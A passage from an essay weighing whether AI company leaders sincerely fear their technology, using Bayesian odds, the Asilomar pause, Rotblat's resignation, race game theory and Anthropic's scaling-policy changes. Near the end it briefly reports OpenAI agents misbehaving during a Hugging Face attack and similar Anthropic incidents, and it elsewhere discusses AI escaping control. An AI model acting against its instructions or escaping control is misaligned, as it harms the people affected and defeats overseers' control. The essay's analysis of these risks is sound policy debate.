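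Delaying a share sale is a strange test of worry, though. Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, yet Altman postponed a listing and gave safety as the reason. By that test, Altman would be more worried than Amodei, the reverse of Karpf's own judgement. Selling shares also doesn't make AI models more dangerous, except by paying for the computing power to train the next one.

A critic can combine the claim that the leaders are feigning fear with the charge of recklessness, which accepts that they are sincere. Either they are pretending or they are knowingly endangering everyone, and we shouldn't trust them in either case. This is a fairly good argument for taking the decision away from the companies, and it doesn't require knowing what Amodei believes. But it is no reason to ignore the warning. If the leaders are reckless believers, then the people in charge of the technology know it well, sincerely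 fear it and are still careless with it, which is more worrying than the warning alone.

### How far the odds fall

In the worked example, a warning that helped the company raised the odds that its leader was a believer from even to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. We can now add that the leader keeps building. We assume that a non-believer would keep building with probability 0.98, since someone who sees no danger has hardly any reason to stop.

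The result then depends on how likely a believer would be to go on. If that probability is 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.98, or about 0.1. The odds fall to about 0.2 to 1, and the probability of belief falls to 17 per cent. If it is 0.7, the ratio is about 0.71 and the probability of belief falls only to 59 per cent. The table also shows the result for a leader whose warning hurt the company and so had already raised the probability of belief to 94 per cent.

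| Probability that a believer goes on building | Likelihood ratio | Belief, if the warning helped the company (67% before) | Belief, if the warning hurt the company (94% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 17% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 38% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 51% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 59% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 65% | 94% |

Lowering the figure for non-believers from 0.98 to 0.9 would only raise the 17 per cent to 18 and the 59 per cent to 61. The results depend almost entirely on the estimate of what a believer would do. Someone who finds the fertilizer comparison convincing is in effect putting that estimate at 0.1 or lower.

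There are two reasons to put the chance that a believer would keep building higher for people who run AI companies. The first is selection. A programmer who decided in 2015 that AI was too dangerous to build probably went into other work and doesn't run an AI company today. Any believers who did reach the top are mostly people whom the belief didn't stop. For the same reason, it is easy to count the building twice. If you started with even odds that the head of a company that builds frontier AI is sincere, you had already taken the building into account. Continuing to build after a shock, such as the Hugging Face break-in, would be newer evidence.

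The other reason is that some people seem to have believed in the danger before they started building AI. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to the record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. He had no product to promote, so the concern was probably sincere. He later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. A cynic could answer that the belief faded once there was money to be made, but that is harder to say of Hubinger, who in September put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent and kept his job. In the same post, which Shultz (2026) quotes in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, he wrote that he believed "Anthropic is trying its best".

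A few people in one industry are a small sample. Scientists in other fields have also come to fear their own work, and some did stop.

### The biologists who paused

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to join genes from bacteria to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, hoped to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan in a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought and then postponed the *E. coli* experiment. Berg later explained that several scientists feared the bacteria might escape and cause cancer, and that his group chose to wait until it could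 be sure there was no risk.

Within three years, researchers had learned to splice DNA from different species together fairly easily. Berg and six colleagues met in April 1974 to discuss what to do. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In July the group published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Many scientists protested. Yet everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The pause lasted until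 February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under strict guidelines.

This is the best historical support for the argument that a believer would stop. The people who raised the alarm had to delay their own experiments, and many of them were much less certain of disaster than Hubinger is.

But they gave up only two kinds of experiment, for about seven months, and a conference was already planned to decide what came next. Most worked at universities or other non-profit laboratories, largely with public funding, and could do other research in the meantime. Their rivals paused too. Baker is asking an AI company to give up its entire business, possibly for good.

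The biologists' restraint also weakened once there was money in the field. Yi describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter calling for it. The university's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, reported a discussion about how the application would look to other scientists, whom Stanford was advising to "go slow". Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and in the subsequent race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at his university broke the safety rules from Asilomar. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work for later controversies, partly because they were "often beset with economic self-interest".

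He also reported that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The biologists showed their sincerity by pausing their work, which AI companies have mostly not done, but the danger the biologists feared never appeared.

### The physicist who left

Time's *DOOMSDAY* gave only one precedent for the biologists' pause. In 1939, a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use. They were asking for secrecy, and the United States was soon building an atomic bomb.

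Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Allied atomic bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. According to *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), a biography by Martin Underwood, he thought the only way to stop Hitler from using such a weapon was for the Allies to have one too. Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944. He soon saw how enormous an effort the bomb required and doubted that Germany could manage it, but he kept working, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned at the end of the year that they had abandoned their project, he resigned. *Retrospective*, John Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, called him the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds.

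For many of the others, too, Germany had been the main reason to take part. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir of the project, Rotblat recalled asking them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations would come true. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat considered even these people a conscientious minority, since most scientists there were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

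Nobody counted how many people shared Rotblat's original motive. If there were only ten, including him, then nine carried on after that motive had gone, and the estimate for believers would be about 0.9.

This comparison also has faults, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Rotblat couldn't have ended the project by leaving it, whereas a chief executive has a real chance of ending a company's work and so has less excuse for carrying on. The physicists were building a weapon that somebody would have to decide to use. Amodei and Hubinger fear a technology that could escape control and kill its makers, so self-preservation gives them a further reason to stop. Los Alamos was also a secret wartime military laboratory. Security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving, according to The New York Review of Books, so he couldn't persuade anyone to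 follow him, whereas AI researchers who resign can explain their reasons publicly.

However, Rotblat left because his reason for building the bomb had disappeared, so he is a poor example of somebody who stops out of fear of their own product. He kept working on it despite his worries while he thought Germany might still build one, and forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

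We can't derive a number for AI executives from either episode, but 0.1 looks too low for the probability that a sincere one would keep building. The biologists stopped when they had little to lose, the pause was brief and everyone took part. At Los Alamos, where people thought leaving could end their careers, almost nobody left. The head of a trillion-dollar company has more to lose than either group. Something like 0.7 seems more reasonable, which would make continuing to build only weak evidence against a leader's sincerity.

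### Reasons to go on without a rival

AI leaders usually explain why they don't stop by pointing to competitors. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, David Krueger describes them as desperate for something to step in and defuse the race. But a believer could have reasons to continue even without a race.

The most respectable reason for someone who believes the warnings to keep developing AI is that it could do enormous good. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 30 million more deaths, and a leader who cared about those people would be reluctant to wait.

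But the same arithmetic can justify waiting. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, even ignoring everyone who would be born later. A year's delay is then worth it if it lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who thinks another year of safety research would lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9 should therefore wait. The delay is not worth it for someone who thinks researchers would learn nothing in that year, which is roughly the reason Amodei gave in 2023 for opposing a slowdown.

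So the hope of cures is a stronger reason to build AI eventually than to build it as fast as possible. I think critics would do better to focus on speed, because a believer might well keep building AI but would be less likely to do it at full speed. Derek Thompson took this approach in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), writing that AI's leaders talk as if they want someone to make them brake, while "pressing down on the accelerator with every fiber of their being".

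A leader might also give the warning sincerely but think the risk is small, or that people will get it under control in time. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical commentary on another of Amodei's essays, describes his strategy as relying on humanity's history of "pulling through seemingly at the last minute". Anyone as pessimistic as Hubinger about Anthropic's progress on alignment would find it harder to use this excuse.

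Finally, people often fail to do what they think is right, which philosophers call weakness of will. Unlike someone with the ambition that Karpf describes, who has decided that success matters more, a weak-willed person thinks that stopping matters more but carries on anyway, like a smoker who means to give up. Rotblat's colleagues who agreed that the project should end, but worried about their careers, come close to this. Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", as Quartz noted, and he could recognise the trap and still be caught in it.

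### The people who haven't agreed to the risk

Even if a leader has thought hard about the benefits and sincerely concludes that a 10 per cent risk of extinction is worth taking, there is still the serious objection that the risk falls on everybody else, who haven't agreed to it. A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth a 10 per cent chance of death still needs the patient's consent.

Biologists faced the same objection in the 1970s. The Genetics and Society Group, made up of scientists and activists, argued that scientists alone shouldn't decide who would benefit from genetic engineering and who would bear its risks. One of its members, Ethan Signer, had taught Mertz at MIT. Yi reports that the planners of Asilomar considered inviting Signer, and that he proposed discussing the effects on society, but that they didn't invite him in the end. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues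 that the meeting's real legacy was scientists governing themselves, more than any of the rules they wrote.

One reply is that we all impose risks on strangers without asking, for example by driving, and that ordinary life would be impossible if every pedestrian had a veto. But the risk from one car journey is tiny, pedestrians mostly benefit from roads too, and legislatures they can vote for set the speed limits. A private company that takes a 10 per cent risk with everyone's life can't claim that the risk is tiny, and until there is a law on the subject, it can't claim that an elected legislature has set the limits.

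A better reply is that delay also harms people. Someone who will die next year of a disease that AI might have cured hasn't consented to a pause, so consent can't settle the matter as simply as it does in surgery, where doing nothing is always permitted. But it doesn't follow that the company should choose between the people harmed by delay and the people AI might harm, particularly when it earns money from going ahead.

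Warning people is a start, because nobody can agree to a risk they haven't heard of, but it isn't the same as asking whether they accept the risk. Baker's comparison makes the AI companies look better on consent than it should, because a farmer who hears the warning can stop buying the fertilizer, while someone who never uses a chatbot would still die in the same catastrophe as everyone else.

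## The reply that stopping alone would not help

AI leaders usually answer critics like Baker by saying that a company stopping alone would only hand its place to a rival. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

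If the reply is right, a sincere leader would nearly always keep building (a probability of about 0.9, in the terms of the earlier table), so continuing to build would be almost no evidence against a leader's sincerity. But a leader who had no fears about AI could give the same reply, so we need to know whether it is true and what else someone who believed it would do.

### A pause with conditions

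In June, Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that they expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Each laboratory would need a way to check on the others, and they would all have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Favaro and Clark thought compliance would be harder to check than it was for nuclear missiles, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. Whoever cheated might take the lead. They wrote that a pause by one laboratory could begin immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would change which laboratory was ahead without starting the public deliberation they thought was missing.

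They also made the stronger claim that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A company that thinks its product might kill people needs this claim to justify continuing. If stopping alone made no difference to the danger, its leaders could stop and at least not cause the harm themselves.

Amodei gave three reasons in November for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. Only one, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, was about rivals. The other two, that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely, would still apply if every competitor agreed to stop. This doesn't fit well with what he said in January, or with the June paper, which favored having the option of a temporary pause. He may have been rejecting only a long or complete stop, but outsiders can't tell from the essay how long or complete a pause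 Anthropic would join.

Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible is consistent with the reply. A careful company has a reason to stay ahead of a careless one only if care affects the outcome, and care would make no difference if AI would escape control whoever built it. The promise would be worth more if he had described what evidence would convince him to stop.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

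Anthropic once had a rule that it would pause on its own if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the safeguards weren't ready. The rule was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks published in September 2023. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

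A footnote contained an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how it widened. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

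Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Nolan reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued.

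In the announcement of its new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition for relaxing its rule. It wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. RAND, a research institute, had called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Uncertain tests and impossible safeguards would be problems even for a company with no rivals. Anthropic took these problems as reasons to relax the rule, but somebody who believed the warnings might take them as reasons to stop.

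The new policy still contains two promises to delay, but both depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them.

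Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is what AI leaders say they face. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, but a company can be ahead in sales without clear evidence that nobody will soon match its models. Anthropic issued four more versions by July, and the latest still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also saw that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards. But they thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and they criticized the company for letting people think the commitment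 was firmer than it was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of another commentator's summary that Anthropic had "stopped pretending" to have red lines at which it would pause alone.

The change is only weak evidence about sincerity. An executive who believed that pausing alone backfires would have made it, but so would one who wanted nothing to interrupt growth in the months before a share sale. It is stronger evidence about how much to rely on Anthropic's promises, because the pledge was supposed to constrain the company, which removed the constraint and faced only some criticism.

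### Trust or temptation

A simple game shows when a company would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and measure how good each result is for the company making the choice, counting both its profits and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 1 |
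| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. On average, slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when *p* is more than one half. A company that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival slowing should slow (2.8 against 2.6), and one that sees a 40 per cent chance should race (2.2 against 2.4). If both are already slowing, neither wants to start racing, so the only obstacle is each company's doubt that the other will slow.

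Suppose instead that racing while the rival slows is worth 5 rather than 3, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than slowing whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because even a company that was certain its rival would slow would race. Both would end up with 2 when they could have had 4. If an enforcer takes 1.5 from any company that races, slowing becomes the better choice for both.

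Between these cases, a company needs more trust in its rival as the prize for racing grows. If racing against a slow rival is worth 3.5, a company should slow only when it thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to slow too.

The size of that prize depends partly on how dangerous the company believes the race is. A leader who thinks racing could kill everyone should value winning less than a leader who sees no danger. Sincere fear therefore makes the companies' situation less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like the game in which they only need to trust each other. Hassabis and Amodei described that kind of game at Davos when they said they would favor a pause that everyone joined.

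The companies' saying so isn't strong evidence that they are in that game. In both games, a company does better when its rival slows, whatever the company itself plans to do. A company that intended to race would still want its competitors to believe in a joint pause, so offering one does little to show that a company would stop until it also acts to bring the pause about.

### What happens in models of the race

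Economists and philosophers have studied more realistic versions of this game. An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to finish sooner. Adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can raise the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival just behind it has a reason to skimp on safety.

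Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, distinguish the two games above by how bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be. Their players are countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When a country fears losing the race more than it fears catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, particularly if the two countries are nearly level. When fear of catastrophe is greater, a joint pause is also stable, though each side still worries about pausing alone. If that fear is great enough, each side pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses but the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the common assumption that AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the dangers make racing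 a bad choice even for a selfish player.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, but a disaster would end everybody's profits. If the risk is high enough, each wants to stop provided that the other does. Suppose they reach a point where further progress isn't worth the risk even for a company whose rival has stopped. Either company can then end the race by stopping first, knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on.

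This works only if the rival notices quickly and each company trusts the other to act rationally. If companies notice a stop too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably the type that never stops. Better monitoring can also backfire, because a company that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

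The later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can speed up or slow down as they like while safety research advances steadily. When disaster is unlikely, racing is the only equilibrium the paper finds. At middling risk, both racing and pacing can last, and at high risk only pacing can. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest AI models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. It is easier to sustain if companies care about harm to other people as well as their own profits, as AI leaders say they do. If their warnings are sincere, cooperation should be easier for them than for the purely selfish companies in the model. They could also remove one obstacle themselves by ending the secrecy about their internal AI models.

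*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives the reply more support. In its illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk still falls, but by much less.

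People may also race for reasons that these models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money, but repeatedly choosing it increased the volunteer's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The volunteers' choices depended on their appetite for risk, their opponents' choices and their fear of falling behind. Nobody's life was at risk in the experiment, but AI executives, who have far more at stake, probably feel the same fear.

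### Whether a careful company lowers the risk

The claim that stopping would make things worse depends on the company being safer than whoever would replace it. Amodei argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by showing that responsible practices are possible and getting others to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in those practices.

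Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without Anthropic, and its safety research and the practices that others copy lower that by 3 percentage points. If its presence in the race also added 2 points by making everyone hurry, the risk would be 19 per cent. But if it added 4 points, the risk would be 21 per cent, and Anthropic would have made the world more dangerous despite doing everything it promised. Nobody can measure either effect to within a few points.

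There is good evidence that competitors copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such policies. They add that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is harder to show that the copying made AI safer. Companies can also copy a weakened policy, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

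The evidence for acceleration includes Amodei's admission that being ahead "accelerates the field". He accepts this because he thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he says in a footnote that the approach also works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if Anthropic can set a good example from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier. He also thinks the safety standard others are copying is still far too low. In Gan's model, each new laboratory makes the others race harder, so a newcomer has to be much safer than its rivals just to offset the effect of its arrival.

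Even if founding Anthropic was a mistake, closing it now wouldn't necessarily help. Its researchers could join competitors, its customers would buy from them, and the methods it has published would remain in use. Equally, a good case for founding it doesn't show that it should develop AI at full speed today.

A more basic difficulty is that every company in the race can make the same argument. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the most powerful AI. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. American companies point to competition from China, and Chinese companies can say the same about America. Each company may sincerely think it is the careful one, and the more companies that think so, the more competitors there are. We should therefore give little weight to a company's opinion that it is safer than its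 rivals, and more to the judgment of outsiders who can inspect several companies.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it. Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take it very seriously when they think about particular cases. Yet he thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, because refusing to do harm prevents nothing if somebody else would do the same harm.

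Glover also considered harms that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred plates. Nobody would miss a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Under his principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) covers, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, even though no victim could notice what that bandit took. Likewise, an AI company can't excuse itself by saying that it adds only a little to a risk that several companies create.

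But the principle doesn't quite answer a company that says a rival would take its place. If one bandit stays at home and another steals those beans instead, the villagers go just as hungry. The AI companies go further and claim that the replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that judging only by the results leaves out George's own convictions, which matter to what he should do. That may be a reason for a researcher to resign. For everyone else, whose lives are at risk, it matters more whether George would slow the work down by taking the job.

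Fairness is another possible objection. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) contrasts somebody who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with somebody who doesn't vote, which adds to nobody's work. Glover sees an important difference between them, but the notes reply that failing to do your part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. This would count against a company that kept racing after its rivals had slowed, but the objection is much weaker while everyone is racing, because no other company is yet doing its part either.

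The excuse is weakest where it treats the future as certain. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) examines cases in which one person's act seems to make no difference although many such acts together do harm. He answers that we usually can't rule out that our act will be the one that makes the difference, so we should count that chance. Suppose the risk is 19 per cent if a careful company keeps building, 20 per cent if it stops and nobody follows, and 10 per cent if it stops and the others follow. Stopping then lowers the expected risk if the chance that the others follow is more than 1 in 10.

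In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar case for a whole country. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's essay doesn't include a conditional pause like this, although a pause that ends if nobody joins it would sacrifice much less than stopping for good. One company is in a weaker position than a government because it can't negotiate with China, but it could announce a pause of a few weeks and name the conditions for extending it.

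### What a company that meant it would lobby for

Anyone who believes that only competition prevents a slowdown should want somebody to restrain all the competitors at once. In both versions of the game, a company gets 2 when everyone races and 4 when everyone slows. It should therefore support a binding rule even if complying reduces its payoff by any amount less than 2. It should also want inspectors who can verify that rivals comply, and accept them in its own offices. A company that didn't believe in the danger would see much less benefit in a joint slowdown, unless it hoped the rule would protect its lead.

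Anthropic has written part of this test into its policy. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors are creating similar risks anyway, it must publicly report what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

The companies' record on actual legislation is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. It would have covered companies doing business in the state, wherever they were based, so it addressed much of the worry about losing to a less careful American rival. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked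 to narrow the bill, including by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After it was amended, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

In 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, while Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to block such laws without replacing them with federal ones. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires developers to publish their safety plans. Complying would require little change from Anthropic, which already published one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

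Williams and Freund nevertheless wrote after the February policy change that if only regulation could solve the collective action problem, as Anthropic's own logic implied, the company should have been pushing harder for it. Anthropic did more later in the year. In June it planned to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model even before its release, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposed protecting companies from lawsuits just because they had complied with the federal law.

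These proposals would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors, and the waiting period would affect the work that Anthropic says has made its engineers so much faster. By Lifland's estimate, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. So Amodei's law would place a real burden on his company but fall far short of the slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. Amodei also backs three bills meant to hold back China's AI development, but this is weaker evidence of concern, because the bills would mainly burden other companies and countries.

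All four companies, or their AI divisions, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Meta and Nvidia. They agreed to safety controls and audits. Signing was an easy way to look cooperative because the accord, as Gan points out, has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. In his model, it doesn't slow the race at all.

Support for a costly law can be moderately strong evidence of sincerity, and opposition can be stronger evidence of insincerity than continuing to build is. Suppose that a leader who believed both the warning and the reply would support a well-designed binding law with probability 0.8, and that a leader who believed neither would support it with probability 0.3. Starting from the 67 per cent in the earlier example, support raises the probability of belief to 84 per cent, and opposition lowers it to 36 per cent. Positions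 on real bills are usually harder to interpret, because a believer can object that a particular bill is badly written or that the rules should be federal. That objection becomes less convincing if the company opposes one bill after another and never proposes a stricter one.

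## Who gains when a company calls its product dangerous

A company that backs a strict law may expect to profit from it, which would make its support weaker evidence of sincerity. Critics have suggested at least five ways AI companies could profit from warning about their products or asking for a slowdown. Critics often combine these theories, although some of them conflict. For example, a company that wants to impress customers with its model's power has no obvious reason to want the government to restrict the model. Anyone who switches freely between the theories can explain whatever a company says, so each theory needs its own test.

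In terms of the earlier worked example, each theory is a reason to think a leader who saw no danger might warn anyway, but none is a reason to think there is no danger. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) think the executives may well be deceiving the public, but that AI could still wipe out humanity.

### Danger as advertising

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. As Alexander summarises the idea, an AI model clever enough to kill everybody must be clever enough for office work. The model's maker would gain, as would its investors and chip suppliers.

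If this is what the warnings are for, we would expect companies to talk mostly about how capable their own models are, and to do so around product launches and share sales. Anthropic's June paper fits this pattern fairly well. It appeared three days after the company announced its filing, and its evidence that AI was speeding up, such as the amount of code that Claude writes, would also be good advertising for Claude.

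The September warnings fit less well. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack alarmed Amodei, and he admitted that Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents. Businesses want capable agents, but they also want agents that do what they're told, so admitting to these incidents doesn't promote the product the way a warning about its power might.

Some people also sell AI without warning that it is dangerous. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If frightening people were a very good way to sell AI, LeCun would be giving up an easy advantage, though a company without a frontier model might struggle to frighten anyone.

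The theory also explains claims of danger better than it explains calls for a slowdown. Investors who pay a high price for a fast-growing company don't usually want a limit on its growth. The two messages often appear in the same essay, so readers can easily treat a motive for one as a motive for both.

### Changing the subject

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk of extinction puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she objects that it draws attention away from existing dangers, such as armies' current use of AI systems to kill people. The article also lists mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centers among the subjects that the companies would rather avoid. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a similar complaint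 in their 2023 reply to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause.

Any company with present-day critics could gain from this distraction, including companies far from the frontier. If distraction were the aim, we would expect their leaders to focus on distant, hypothetical disasters and say little about what has already gone wrong. But Amodei's essay relied on a hacking incident from two months before and named cyberattacks and economic disruption among the risks. It's hard to see how it could have distracted anyone from hacking. Distraction from military uses and data centers is more plausible.

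The theory also assumes that warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with. However, legislators and newspaper editors can take up only a limited number of issues at a time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in Congress.

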